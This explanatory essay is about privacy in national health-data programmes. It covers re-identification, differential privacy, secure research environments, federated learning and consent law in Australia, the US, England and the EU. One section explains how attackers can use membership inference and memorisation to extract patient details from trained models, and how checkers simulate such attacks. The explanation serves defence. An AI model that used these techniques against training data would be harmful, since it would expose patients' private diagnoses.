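### The Australian government's response

The health minister admitted that doctors could be identified but reportedly said that no patient information had been compromised. The government also tried to make re-identification a crime, but its bill never became law. The bill was introduced on 12 October 2016 and would have applied from 29 September, the day after the government announced it, according to the Parliament of Australia (2017). Researchers could therefore have been prosecuted for work that was legal when they did it. In a dissent published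 by the Parliament of Australia, Labor and Greens senators called the bill disproportionate and said it neglected the agencies that had released poorly protected data.

In 2018, the privacy commissioner found that the department had broken privacy law by making doctors identifiable and by failing to take adequate care. The department gave a binding promise to improve, and it had already limited the data to approved research organisations. But the commissioner decided that patients were not "reasonably identifiable". Someone trying to identify a patient would need to know unusual facts about them or have a very detailed medical history. Because the data covered only a tenth of the population, an apparent match might also be the wrong person.

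The commissioner's reasoning fairly describes the risk to an average patient, but it is less convincing as a judgement on the whole release. The mothers and footballers in the study could be identified from ordinary public facts, and the reasoning takes little account of what an insurer or bank already knows. The OAIC report itself expresses doubt that such detailed data could ever be made safe for full public release and still be useful.

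The commissioner's point about sampling also applies much less to a national programme, because a unique match is much more likely to be the right person when the dataset covers nearly everyone. Culnane and colleagues estimated that the same searches on the whole population would have given them 30 or 40 very confident identifications instead of seven uncertain ones.

The Melbourne team later re-identified people in another public dataset, released by the state of Victoria. In *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), they call that release a predictable result of the federal government's refusal to deal with the earlier release.

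### How likely is a real attack?

Defenders of health-data research reply that attacks on controlled data are rare, and the known cases mostly support this. The health datasets in Gadotti and colleagues' list of successful real-world attacks came from Australia and Washington State, and were publicly available. The people behind such attacks were mainly academics and journalists trying to expose a weakness.

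Australia offers a rough comparison between restricted and open access. From 2005, approved research organisations could buy a sample of prescription records that the government had scrambled, and apparently nobody publicly broke the encryption. When the government publicly released a larger dataset scrambled by a similar method, researchers broke the encryption in less than six weeks. Limiting access probably protected patients, but it also left the flaw unnoticed for over a decade.

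The absence of known re-identification attacks is weak evidence that they are rare, because an insurer or a jealous former partner who found someone's record would have no reason to announce it. If attacks are rare because few people can reach the data, the protection comes mainly from access controls. De-identification would offer much less protection if a copy leaked.

Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, argues in Techdirt's *RFK Jr. Wants Your Medical Records* (2026) that anonymising data protects privacy far less than US officials claim. She links to a review by Gadotti and colleagues, which supports her argument for detailed records that leave the institution holding them. But the review also finds that totals and other aggregate results are much safer in practice than individual records, and most studies need to publish only such results.

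### What a trained model can reveal

A trained model contains numbers rather than patient records, but this doesn't make it anonymous. A model can reveal information about the people in its training data in two main ways.

Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. Models tend to make more confident predictions for records they were trained on. An attacker could exploit this by training similar models, some with the person's record and some without, and comparing their predictions for that record. If the real model's prediction is closer to those of the models trained with the record, the person was probably in the training data.

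An attack that shows a person's record was used to train a model would reveal a diagnosis if the training data came from patients at an HIV clinic, but very little if it covered almost everyone in England, since anyone could guess that a given resident was included. Even then, a successful attack would be a warning that the model had kept traces of individual records.

Memorisation, in which a model stores details of a particular record and can reproduce them, is more worrying for a national model. Gadotti and colleagues report that language models have output names and social security numbers from their training text. The risk generally falls as the training set grows, but it is higher for people with unusual records. An attack that fails on the average patient may therefore still succeed on someone with a rare disease.

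Memorisation can be hard to distinguish from good medical prediction. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with tuberculosis. A model should predict the disease if the input includes a cough and weight loss. If it predicts tuberculosis from only high blood pressure and knee pain, it may have memorised that patient's record.

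Researchers tested EHRMamba2, a model that generates patient histories, on the public hospital dataset used to train it. In one test, they gave the model part of a patient's record and compared what it generated with what had happened to the patient. The more codes from the record they supplied, the closer the match. However, the closest matches were mostly routine laboratory tests with normal results, which would reveal little about the patient.

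Another test looked for sensitive diagnoses. The researchers gave the model part of a patient's record, with every code directly related to the diagnosis removed, and had it generate many possible continuations. They flagged the patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30 per cent of them.

| Diagnosis | Flagged from basic facts such as age and sex | Flagged from 50 codes | Share of those flags that were correct | Share of all cases found |
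|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0 | 23 | 41% | 1.8% |
| Substance abuse | 0 | 162 | 58% | 8.4% |
| Mental health | 0 | 202 | 72% | 11.4% |

The zeros are reassuring because most strangers would know only basic facts. Someone with 50 codes from a patient's record, such as an insurer, could sometimes use the model to learn a diagnosis the patient had kept from them, though even then the model missed most cases.

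The table doesn't show how many of the correct answers came from memory. The model predicted HIV for one patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is a medically sound inference. For a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department after falls, it suggested alcohol abuse in 31 per cent of the continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged this case for further checks because the record contained so little to base a prediction on. But doctors also associate repeated falls with drinking, so the model may have learned a general pattern. Comparing its answers for patients in the training data with its answers for similar patients outside it would help show which answers came from memory.

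The results can't simply be applied to Foresight, because its England version was trained on data from a far larger population. The training data contained about 40 events for each of the model's 243 million parameters, so the model can't have stored most records, though it might have stored some unusual ones. Researchers inside the secure environment could run tests like these on Foresight, so medConfidential goes too far in arguing that very large models embed patient data "in a way no one can check". However, such tests can't prove that no attack would ever work.

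### Differential privacy

Even totals can expose individuals. A website might report how many people have a condition but withhold any count below five. A user asks how many people in a city have HIV and gets 212. The user then asks for the same count without men born on 1 January 1984 in a certain postcode, and gets 211. If only one man fits that description, the user now knows that he has HIV. Gadotti and colleagues cite a study that found nine of 35 US state websites for public health data were open to this kind of attack.

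Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2006, limits what anyone can learn about a person from a published result. The method adds a controlled amount of randomness, so that the result would be almost as likely if that person's record were missing. A method *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one person's record, and for any set of possible results *S*:

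P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values are safer. With ε = 0, the result would not depend on anyone's record and would be useless. With ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, including a person's record can make any result at most three times as likely. If someone thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a woman was in an HIV clinic's data, seeing the result could raise that to at most 25 per cent. This limit holds whatever else that person knows, which is the method's main advantage over k-anonymity.

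The cost is accuracy. The usual way to protect a count is to add a random number with a standard deviation of √2/ε. For ε = 0.1, that is about 14, whatever the size of the group:

| People with the condition | Typical error | Error as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 14 | 0.3% |
| 200 | 14 | 7% |
| 20 | 14 | 71% |

A national estimate of diabetes would hardly change, but a count of 20 people with a rare disease would be nearly useless. Figures for small ethnic groups lose accuracy in the same way. This is a problem for national programmes, because one of the best reasons for having them is to study rare diseases and small minorities. *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off* (2025) similarly finds that anonymisation in business can work only when the insights needed are on a much larger scale than the unit it protects.

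Privacy losses also add up across published results. Suppose a programme publishes 100 counts that could all include the same patient and wants a total ε of 1. If the losses are simply added, each count can have an ε of only 0.01, which raises the typical error to about 141. Better accounting methods can reduce this error, but no programme can publish unlimited accurate results without exposing individuals.

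Developers can also train a model with differential privacy, which limits how much each patient's record can change the model's parameters and adds noise to those changes. According to Gadotti and colleagues, strong privacy protection often makes such models much less accurate, and accuracy can fall most for under-represented groups.

In practice, organisations mostly choose weaker protection. The review finds that most real uses have an ε between 2 and 28.8, although Dwork has argued that safe values should not exceed about 1.1. At ε = 10, the snoop's 10 per cent suspicion could, in the worst case, rise to near certainty, though tests suggest that even a large ε can stop many known attacks. An organisation that announces "differential privacy" without giving its ε therefore tells patients very little about how well they are protected. It should also state what the guarantee covers, because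 protection for one hospital visit is much weaker than protection for a patient's whole history.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are artificial records generated by a model that has learned the patterns in real ones. Since no synthetic patient corresponds to a real person, nobody can match the records to names in the usual way. But if the model has memorised an unusual patient's record, it may generate a close copy of it. The review describes successful attacks on synthetic data, mostly against people with unusual records.

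Data holders can add differential privacy to synthetic data, as Israel's Ministry of Health did when it released synthetic records of live births with an ε of 9.98. The NHS has published synthetic emergency department records.

Synthetic records may also lack the pattern a researcher is looking for, such as a rare side effect, because the model that generated them may have failed to reproduce it. Researchers can safely use synthetic records to learn how a database is organised and to write and test analysis code, but they should run that code on the real records before believing the result.

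## Secure environments and who may analyse the data

Detailed medical histories can identify people even without names, so national programmes protect them mainly by controlling who can use them and how. The older method was to approve a researcher's plans, agree a contract and send out a copy of the data. UK Biobank, the volunteer study whose records trained Delphi-2M, worked this way when it opened to researchers in 2012. Researchers downloaded de-identified data to their own computers and agreed to delete them when the project ended, according to a report by the study's oversight committee (UK Biobank, 2026).

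It is hard to check that every institution has kept such a promise. The committee now recommends auditing past projects to confirm that researchers deleted their copies, some of which could be more than ten years old. A data holder also can't correct a mistake once others have copies. Australia's health department took its billing records offline in 2016, but it couldn't take back the roughly 1,500 copies that had already been downloaded.

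In a secure environment, analysts log in to a controlled computer system, work on the records there and take away only their results. The system's operator can record what each analyst does and cut off access immediately. In *Innovation in the NHS* (2026), a transcript of evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, Melanie Ivarsson, chief executive of the UK's new Health Data Research Service (HDRS), likens this to a reading library rather than a lending library.

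### The Five Safes

Many secure environments, including NHS England's, follow the Five Safes, a framework that Britain's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s.

| Safe | What the programme asks | What this helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| People | Does the researcher have the right training, and has an institution accepted responsibility for them? | Use by people who are careless or hard to hold to account |
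| Projects | Is the study lawful, ethical and of public benefit? | Use for a purpose patients would reject, such as setting insurance premiums |
| Settings | Who can log in, and can records leave? | Copying and theft |
| Data | Do the records contain only the details the study needs? | Recognising a patient while working on the data |
| Outputs | Could a result reveal something about one person? | Leaks through tables and graphs |

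"Safe" here is a matter of degree, and strict controls in one row can make up for looser ones in another. For example, synthetic records for teaching can go on a public website, but real records with exact dates need strict controls in every other row.

UK Biobank's recent troubles show what can happen when one of the five is missing. It introduced a secure platform in 2020 and in 2024 made this the normal way to use its data. In April 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed to say that UK Biobank's de-identified data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace. UK Biobank found three listings. In one case, a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's account to export the data. In another, a temporary hospital employee had done the same. The marketplace's owner, Alibaba, removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

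The projects had approval and the records had no names on them. But the platform let researchers download their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained participants' records. UK Biobank, NHS England and the government already knew about this gap, and in 2025 they had agreed to keep GP data off the platform until it had output checking, a review of results before researchers download them.

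The UK government asked UK Biobank to pause access until it had a technical way to stop such downloads. *UKB-RAP*, a message from UK Biobank's chief executive (Collins, 2026), describes a plan to reopen access gradually from September. Researchers would at first be unable to download anything. A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. Because the control was added late, scientists who had broken no rules lost months of work.

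### One request through N3C

Suppose a researcher at a US university wants to know which epilepsy drugs autistic children receive and how often those children are later admitted to hospital with seizures. In April 2026, NCATS described how researchers would request access to data for such studies, although it is still building parts of the system.

Chen's university must sign a data use agreement, and she must complete training. She then submits a computable phenotype (here, children with codes for both autism and epilepsy), papers from her university's ethics board and a list of the datasets she wants to link. She must also say how much detail she needs. Only researchers at US institutions can use the most detailed version of the data, which includes dates and ZIP codes. A committee of other researchers may give her informal advice.

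Hospitals with matching patients next receive a notice on a dashboard. Those that have chosen to review individual requests have 30 days to opt out, and N3C treats silence as approval. If silence counted as refusal, the study would lose every hospital that was slow to answer, probably those with the fewest staff to read requests. But silence may only mean that nobody saw the notice, so it is poor evidence that a hospital supports the study.

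NIH's Data Access Committee makes the final decision. It checks that the ethics papers cover the study and its linked data, that the phenotype fits the research question, and that the request respects any limits the hospitals have set. If Chen were to ask for the records of every child in the database, the committee should reject her request. Its members are federal staff from NIH, and NCATS plans to add some from CMS. Hospitals and researchers have seats on a separate 20-member advisory committee.

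Once Chen has approval, the platform puts the matching records into a workspace that only her team can open. She can analyse patient-level data there, although N3C restricts browsing of individual patients. The system logs everything she does. She can take out only aggregate results, such as a table of admission rates, after N3C reviews them for privacy risks. Her access lasts a year, and she can renew it twice, for a maximum of three years. She must also share her results, methods and code with the N3C community.

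According to NCATS, there is "no back door", and federal employees have to follow the same process. The engineers who run the platform need a separate approval that doesn't allow research, and any logged-in user can see who has that approval.

### OpenSAFELY and public logs

OpenSAFELY, an English system that began during the pandemic, gives researchers less direct access to the records. Academics at Oxford University and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine built it with the companies that store most GP records. An English researcher with Chen's question would write the analysis on her own computer and test it on made-up patient records. She would then send the code to OpenSAFELY, which would run it on the real records where they are already stored. She would get back error messages and summary tables, and trained staff would check the tables before release.

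OpenSAFELY also publishes each project, its code and a record of when the code ran, so outsiders can compare what researchers did with what they promised to do. For example, outsiders could see from the code if someone with approval to study asthma had counted abortions instead.

This method slows some work. A researcher who can't look at the records may not notice that one practice enters weights in pounds, and has to write extra code to search for such errors. It also makes a large model harder to develop, because developers usually adjust a model many times after studying its mistakes on individual cases.

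N3C logs activity too, but a log protects patients only if someone reads it. UK Biobank learned of the Xianyu listings from an email, not from its own monitoring. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use that case to argue that approval before access isn't enough. They want oversight to continue for as long as researchers use the data, and institutions to be accountable for what happens. Publishing the logs, as OpenSAFELY does, is an easy way to get more people to read them.

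### Why a trained model is hard to check

A person checking a table knows what to look for, such as a count showing that two people in a small town have HIV. The checker can then withhold the figure or combine the town with its neighbours. The checker also compares the table with earlier ones, because the difference between two counts can expose one person. Ivarsson calls this "a very manual process", and HDRS wants to test whether software could do it.

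*Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) points out that secure environments developed output checking for tables and graphs that people can understand. A checker cannot read a trained model in the same way, because a single parameter means nothing without the others. There are also too many parameters to inspect. Foresight's England version has 243 million, which would take almost eight years to view at one per second without stopping, and many language models have billions.

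Some simpler models are easier to judge. A decision tree sorts patients with a series of questions, such as whether they are over 70. If one branch ends with a single patient, the tree reveals what happened to that person, so a checker can insist on at least ten patients per branch. A nearest-neighbour model can't safely leave the secure environment, because it stores the training records and looks up the most similar ones.

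The checker can test a larger model by attacking a copy of it. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes SACRO-ML, a set of free tools that simulates attacks on a trained model to measure how much it reveals about its training data. Researchers can also assess the risk before training, to avoid spending money on a model that would never pass. But these tests cover only known attacks. If someone later invents a better one, the programme will struggle to recall a model that hospitals have already copied.

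### Should models stay inside?

medConfidential would keep very large models in the secure environment and release only the knowledge gained from them. Developers can test a model's clinical safety there, it argues, and then publish findings that doctors can assess and challenge. Its example is RECOVERY, the British trial that found that the steroid dexamethasone helped certain COVID patients. HDRS has a similar starting position. Ivarsson told the Lords committee that researchers would be able to train AI only in "air-locked" environments, and that HDRS would require a review of anything that came out.

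This works well when the finding fits into a sentence or a short table, but less well for forecasting. A model like Foresight is meant to combine hundreds of facts about Joan Price into a risk for her, which no published summary could do. A ban on exporting models also stops other researchers from reproducing results that depend on a model they can't obtain, as *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* notes.

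One compromise is to keep the model in a secure environment and release only its scores. A hospital would send a patient's record to a secure service, which would run the model and return a score, such as 28 per cent. Scottish doctors already receive SPARRA scores without having a copy of the model. The service would have to handle identifiable patient records and run around the clock. It would also have to limit queries, because someone who can make unlimited queries can attack a model without having a copy.

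This compromise seems the best default for a model trained on a whole population's records without individual consent. The case for release is stronger when a model is small enough to test thoroughly or when the patients agreed to research. Baroness Blackwood, who chairs HDRS, gave the Lords committee the example of PRRDetect, a tool that helps doctors match cancer treatments to a tumour's mutations. Scientists developed it with Genomics England, whose participants consent to research, and Blackwood said it was already in use.

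### Sending the analysis to the records

N3C collects hospitals' records in a central store. In federated analysis, each organisation keeps its own records, runs the same program on them and shares only results or model updates. The FDA's Sentinel system has long monitored drug safety this way.

For simple counts, the two methods can give the same answer. If one province finds 300 cases among 10,000 patients and another finds 100 among 5,000, the combined rate is 400 in 15,000, or 2.7 per cent, and neither province has to reveal who the patients are.

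Training a model takes many rounds. A coordinator sends out the same starting model, each site improves it using its own patients, and the coordinator averages the results. If site *k* has *n*ₖ patients and returns the value *w*ₖ for a parameter, the new value is:

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

A site with 30,000 patients might return 0.40 and a site with 10,000 might return 0.20. The new value is the average weighted by patient numbers, 0.35, which the coordinator sends out for the next round.

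The main advantage of federated analysis is that there is no single store for a thief to copy or a government to take over, and each site can withdraw. But every site needs skilled staff, enough computing power and data in the same format. Patients who use several sites are also harder to follow. For example, a count of children with both autism and epilepsy would miss a child diagnosed with each condition at a different hospital, unless the two hospitals linked their records first. Central stores are better for studies that follow patients across sites.

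Federated analysis suits Canada because each province runs its own health system. The federal government has made sharing health data across provinces central to its 2026 AI strategy, and VITAL, the platform it is funding, uses this method. The Digital Health & Discovery Platform (DHDP) is also building a federated network. Researchers anywhere in Canada would be able to find out what data exist and send their analyses to run where the data are held, so the data would not move.

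In Canada Healthwatch, Regier and Nestor object that this shifts the privacy problem "from the dataset to the model". A model update can reveal a patient's details. If a small clinic trains the model on one new patient, the changes it sends back depend entirely on that patient, and a coordinator who compares the old and new values may be able to reconstruct much of the record. Secure aggregation reduces this risk by hiding each site's contribution. In a simple version, one site adds a secret random number to its figure and another subtracts the same number, so the coordinator learns only the correct total. The finished model may still have memorised details of unusual patients.

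Regier and Nestor want independent experts to test VITAL's models by attacking them before provinces join, and to repeat the tests as new methods appear. This is a reasonable condition for a publicly funded platform. They also argue that Canada has never built the institutions or standards to govern this kind of data sharing, and that this is a bigger problem than fragmented records.

### The Health Data Research Service

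The UK's new service, HDRS, will combine parts of both approaches. It is a government-owned company that covers all four UK nations and is separate from the research institute HDR UK. According to the UK government (2026), it has up to £600 million from the government and Wellcome, a medical research charity. Ivarsson told the Lords that £100 million of this comes from Wellcome, that the money covers five years, and that HDRS should be covering its own costs by about 2030. It will charge researchers and companies for its services.

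It is meant to provide what the OECD calls a "single front door" to a network of secure environments. Researchers would make one standard request for linked GP, hospital, prescribing and death records and, for some studies, scans and genomes. At present they often have to apply to several bodies. Ivarsson had heard of researchers who requested data, had one or even two children, and returned from maternity leave before the data arrived. She wants to cut the wait to weeks.

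HDRS plans to connect existing environments, including 11 regional ones in England, rather than put all the data in one store. Blackwood said that the public was uncomfortable with a single "data lake" under one controller, and that newer technology makes one unnecessary. HDRS is also funding OpenSAFELY. NHS England's evaluation, *Data for Research and Development Programme* (2026), reports that these platforms had supported 559 research projects by December 2025, but that the programme only partly met its five objectives.

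A single point of entry for applications will save little time if the same committees still have to review them. Ivarsson acknowledged this and said HDRS had a mandate to recommend changes across the system, but she expects to have to persuade other bodies where they control access. That could be slow because each region currently has its own process.

In April 2026, a health minister told Parliament that the Health Data Research Service (HDRS) would be operational by December (Ahmed, 2026, *Health Data Research Service*). It had nine staff in June, and about half of its first-year budget was for maintaining existing systems. On 6 December, HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026) announced £7.2 million for eleven projects. One will link 750,000 heart scans to patients' wider records, and another will compare children's care across 14 hospitals.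 A further 43 projects are improving the underlying technology. These are useful steps, but the announcement still describes HDRS as "being built", and the minister's promise will be kept only when researchers can get linked data through it.

### What these controls don't stop

All of these controls depend on the people who run them. An official who wants to misuse the data could still have valid credentials, an approved project and a secure workspace. In N3C, federal staff judge requests from other federal staff, and they work for the department whose order took the platform offline in 2025. The agreements that hospitals signed give them some protection, and hospitals that review requests can opt out of a study they distrust. Output checking doesn't help much because it is designed to catch privacy risks, so a misleading table about vaccines would pass if it revealed nothing private about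 anyone. Outside members on the access committee and a public log like OpenSAFELY's would make misuse harder to hide.

Careless insiders are probably a more common problem. In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, Collins (2026) addresses reports that researchers had unintentionally posted de-identified participant data online when they shared their code. He told participants that UK Biobank had no evidence that anyone had been identified against their wishes. Output checking should catch most such files before they leave a secure environment. It can't stop a researcher from sharing a password or photographing a screen, and it doesn't affect copies already downloaded under the old rules.

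Intruders bypass the controls on requests and outputs. A central store is a more valuable target than a federated network, but the network has more places to break in, and its weakest hospital may have very little security. UK Biobank's committee found that hacking had played no part in the Xianyu case, but still recommended an outside review of UK Biobank's defences. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" cyber rating for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. After preliminary tests, the company could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached this level. Secure environments therefore need people watching for intruders as well as strong protection against break-ins.

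## Legal permission, consent and the right to opt out

Someone must have the authority to put people's records into a secure environment. With individual consent, a programme can use the records of Joan Price, the imaginary heart patient, only if she agrees in advance to a use that someone has described to her. With an opt-out, it can use them unless she objects. With legal permission, a statute, a minister or an ethics body allows the use, and Joan may never hear of it.

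Most national programmes rest on legal permission and let patients opt out of some uses. UK Biobank and All of Us differ because their participants consented. Patients who don't opt out haven't necessarily consented, because they may never have heard of the programme. An opt-out also applies only in the cases set out in the rules, and the bodies that want the data often write those rules.

### The case for not asking

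People who defend using records without consent usually argue that the research benefits the public, that results would be biased if many patients declined, and that the risk to each patient is low.

Many studies that use people's records without asking each of them are beneficial. Scandinavian registers work this way and have supplied some of the best evidence on paracetamol and vaccines. But permission often covers a whole database and whatever researchers later do with it, not just the studies that prove beneficial. Foresight's team had access to the records of 57 million people and has not yet released an accuracy figure. An approval body can partly address this by judging each study separately, though it still has to guess the benefit before anyone can measure it.

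The claim about bias can be put in numbers. If a share *q* of patients is missing from the data, the error in a measured rate is:

error = *q* × (rate among included patients − rate among missing patients)

Suppose a programme asks all patients for consent and half agree. Those who agree have an 8 per cent risk of emergency admission, while the rest, who are older and sicker, have a 14 per cent risk. The average risk across all patients is 11 per cent, so the data understate it by 3 percentage points. If the programme instead uses an opt-out and 5 per cent of patients leave, the same 6-point gap between the groups produces an error of only 0.3 points.

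The argument about bias is a much better reason not to require everyone's consent than it is to deny people an opt-out. medConfidential's *The new Health Data Research Service could be good* (2026) puts the share of patients who have opted out at 2 to 5 per cent and argues that a project which fails for lack of their data would have failed anyway. This is about right for national averages, but less convincing when opt-outs are concentrated in particular groups. If 40 per cent of a small ethnic group opted out, the error for that group would be 2.4 points, and a study of a rare disease might lose patients it couldn't replace. Even so, such a high refusal rate would be an awkward reason to override people's choices.

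Because names are removed and analysts work under supervision, asking millions of people for consent may seem out of proportion to the risk. One objection is that detailed histories are easy to single out even without names, and that the controls depend on the people who run them. Another is that a patient may think a line of research immoral, or may not want her psychiatric history to help build a commercial product, and she has a complaint even if no one ever identifies her. Patients who expect such uses may also tell their doctors less, which would harm both their care and the data.

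Even if all these claims were true, they would justify denying people the right to refuse only if the collective gain also outweighed the individual's say. Most people accept that it does for the reporting of dangerous infections. Defenders add that today's patients benefit from what doctors learned from earlier patients' records and owe something in return, but a duty to contribute to medical knowledge is hardly a duty to contribute to every project an official approves. The case for denying an opt-out is strongest for work such as tracing an outbreak, where a few missing people could ruin the result, and much weaker for training a general model, where losing 5 per cent of the records would make little noticeable difference.

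### The American routes

HIPAA starts from the rule that a hospital needs a patient's written authorisation to release identifiable records for research. The exceptions are broad. Oliva, writing in Techdirt, counts roughly a dozen categories of disclosure that need no authorisation, including research, public health reporting and law enforcement. A researcher who wants the records of Daniel Lopez, the imaginary boy with autism and epilepsy, has two main routes besides fully de-identified data:

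- **A limited data set.** This is the form in which N3C collects its data. The recipient signs an agreement not to identify or contact patients. HIPAA itself doesn't require an ethics body to approve this.
- **A waiver.** An institutional review board (IRB), the ethics committee that reviews research on people, can waive authorisation for identifiable records. It must find that the risk to privacy is minimal, and that the study could not practicably go ahead without the waiver or without the identifiable records.

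A waiver of consent depends largely on how a review board interprets the word "practicably". If a study covers 300,000 patients, many of whom have moved or died, the board will readily accept that asking them all is impracticable. The board often belongs to the institution that wants to do the research.

Federal research ethics rules apply separately, mainly to research that the government funds or conducts. They treat a study of existing records as research on human subjects only if the researcher can readily work out who the patients are. A study of ten million de-identified records may therefore need less ethics review than a drug trial with 20 volunteers. N3C goes further and asks every research team for documents from its ethics board.

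The public health route has fewer conditions. Under HIPAA, a hospital may give identifiable records, without agreement from the patient or an IRB, to an agency that the law authorises to collect them for preventing or controlling disease, injury or disability. The hospital should disclose only the minimum necessary, but it can generally rely on the agency's statement of what that is. HIPAA does not require these disclosures, but state laws require some, such as reports of measles.

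The same records can serve surveillance and research, so the boundary between them is hard to enforce. Counting autism diagnoses each year to follow a trend is surveillance, but testing whether a medicine causes autism looks like research, which would normally need a waiver, a limited data set or authorisation. An agency avoids those conditions if it calls the test surveillance.

HIPAA gives Daniel's parents no right to opt out of these disclosures. They can ask the hospital for a list of those it made for public health or under a waiver in the past six years, but the list need not include disclosures of limited data sets, so N3C might not appear on it. Some state laws are stricter, as are federal rules on addiction treatment records. Oliva also warns that HIPAA's limits no longer apply once data leave the organisations it covers. Patients then depend mostly on what the recipient promised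 in a contract.

### Confidentiality and data protection in England

An English programme has to satisfy two bodies of law. One is the duty of confidentiality, developed by judges, which stops a doctor from passing on what a patient says in confidence unless the patient agrees, the law requires it or there is an overriding public interest. Section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 allows an exception for medical research. The Health Research Authority can let researchers use identifiable records without consent if asking patients is impracticable and anonymous data would not be enough. It takes advice from its Confidentiality Advisory Group before deciding.

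Data protection law requires a lawful basis for using personal data and a further condition for using health data. NHS bodies seldom rely on consent. They usually cite their public duties as the lawful basis and research or public health as the further condition. Since February 2026, the law has expressly stated that commercial work can count as scientific research. The duty of confidentiality applies separately, so a lawful basis under data protection law does not by itself permit researchers to use what a patient told her GP in confidence.

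Each GP practice is the data controller for its own patients' records, which means it decides why and how they are used and is legally responsible for that use. A national body therefore can't simply take them. However, the health secretary can direct NHS England to collect GP data under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and practices must then supply it. NHS England becomes a controller of the copy it receives, so GPs no longer control how that copy is used, but they still have to deal with the patients whose data it contains.

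NHS England therefore promised GPs a voice in how it used the copy, through a Profession Advisory Group that would review applications for GP data. The group has members from the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), plus NHS England's Caldicott Guardian, who is responsible for patient confidentiality. The government's planned single patient record could reduce GPs' control further. According to the BMA (2026), the chair of its GP committee complained in May 2026 that it had had no part in discussions about who would have access to the record or for what purposes.

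### When the National Data Opt-out applies

Since 2018, patients in England have been able to register a National Data Opt-out, which covers confidential information that NHS bodies use for research and planning. An older choice, the Type 1 opt-out, is registered at the GP practice and stops the GP record from leaving it for anything except the patient's care. Joan may well assume that the national one is the stronger of the two. In practice it has wide exceptions:

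| Use of Joan's records | Does the National Data Opt-out stop it? |
|---|---|
| Her own treatment | No |
| A study she has explicitly agreed to join | No |
| Research on identifiable records under section 251 | Usually |
| Research on records that the NHS classes as anonymised | No |
| A collection that the law requires, including one a minister orders | No |
| Control of infectious diseases and similar risks | No |

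The opt-out's exception for anonymised records matters most for national programmes, because NHS England has classed pseudonymised data as anonymised. A patient could register an objection, receive a confirmation, and still have their records included in almost every study that uses the national secure environment. The exception makes sense for a table of totals, but it is much harder to defend for a dated history of every diagnosis and prescription.

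How a project is classified can also determine whether patients can opt out. In June 2025, a hospital trust in Leeds asked for data on patients who had received a new heart valve. Its application described the work as research, but an internal NHS England form classed it as "service evaluation", and on that basis nobody had sought an ethics review. The application also said that opt-outs would not apply. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), the minutes of a panel of independent advisers and staff, records that the panel declined to support the request until the classification was settled. If the work was research, the opt-outs might apply.

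HDRS, the UK's new data service, could exclude everyone who has opted out. medConfidential wants it to do so, but expects the health department to take the decision away from HDRS. The arithmetic above suggests that excluding these people would do little harm to research on most questions, and patients would find the rule far easier to understand than the present one.

### The European Health Data Space

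The European Union's regulation on the European Health Data Space, adopted in 2025, requires hospitals, insurers, registries and other holders of health data to supply that data for approved secondary uses. Each country must appoint a health data access body to decide on applications to use the data.

The regulation lists the purposes that qualify. Public bodies can use the data for public health, policy-making and official statistics. Other applicants can use the data for teaching, improving care and scientific research on health. Research expressly includes training, testing and evaluating algorithms, as well as developing products. The regulation forbids using the data to set insurance premiums, decide on job offers or advertise, and it forbids decisions that harm people on the basis of their records.

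Applicants must explain their purpose and show why they need the data they request. They receive anonymised data by default and must justify any request for pseudonymised records. The access body normally has three months to decide on a complete application, and can take three more. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once, by up to ten more. The work takes place in a secure environment, and only non-personal data may leave it.

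Patients' data can be used without their consent, but they can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. This right is broader than England's National Data Opt-out because it covers pseudonymised records, as long as someone can still find the patient's data in the dataset. However, a country can let public bodies, and organisations working for them, override an opt-out for important public purposes when they can't get the data any other way in time. Opting out also doesn't affect existing permits, so if a person opts out the day after an access body issues a ten-year permit, their data could remain in that project for all ten years.

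Most of the rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029, and those for genomes and some other kinds of data apply from 26 March 2031. Nobody yet knows how strictly the access bodies will interpret the list of permitted purposes. The developers of a model like Foresight would clearly be eligible to apply, since the list includes training algorithms for health research, whereas in England the Foresight team had to fit its work into a permission meant for a pandemic.

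### What permitted Foresight's training

In 2020, NHS Digital, which became part of NHS England in 2023, began collecting coded GP records nationally for COVID-19 planning and research. The collection excluded patients with a Type 1 opt-out. Foresight was trained partly on these data.

After doctors objected, NHS England told Digital Health News that the project came under a data sharing agreement with a consortium of researchers brought together by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre. It said that the Profession Advisory Group had reviewed this agreement and that approved researchers had done all the work inside the secure environment. An NHS England spokesperson had earlier said that the training data were anonymised and that data protection law "would therefore not apply", according to the magazine DESIblitz. The same article reports that patients who had refused to share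 their GP data would be excluded, but that other opt-outs had no effect because the data were de-identified.

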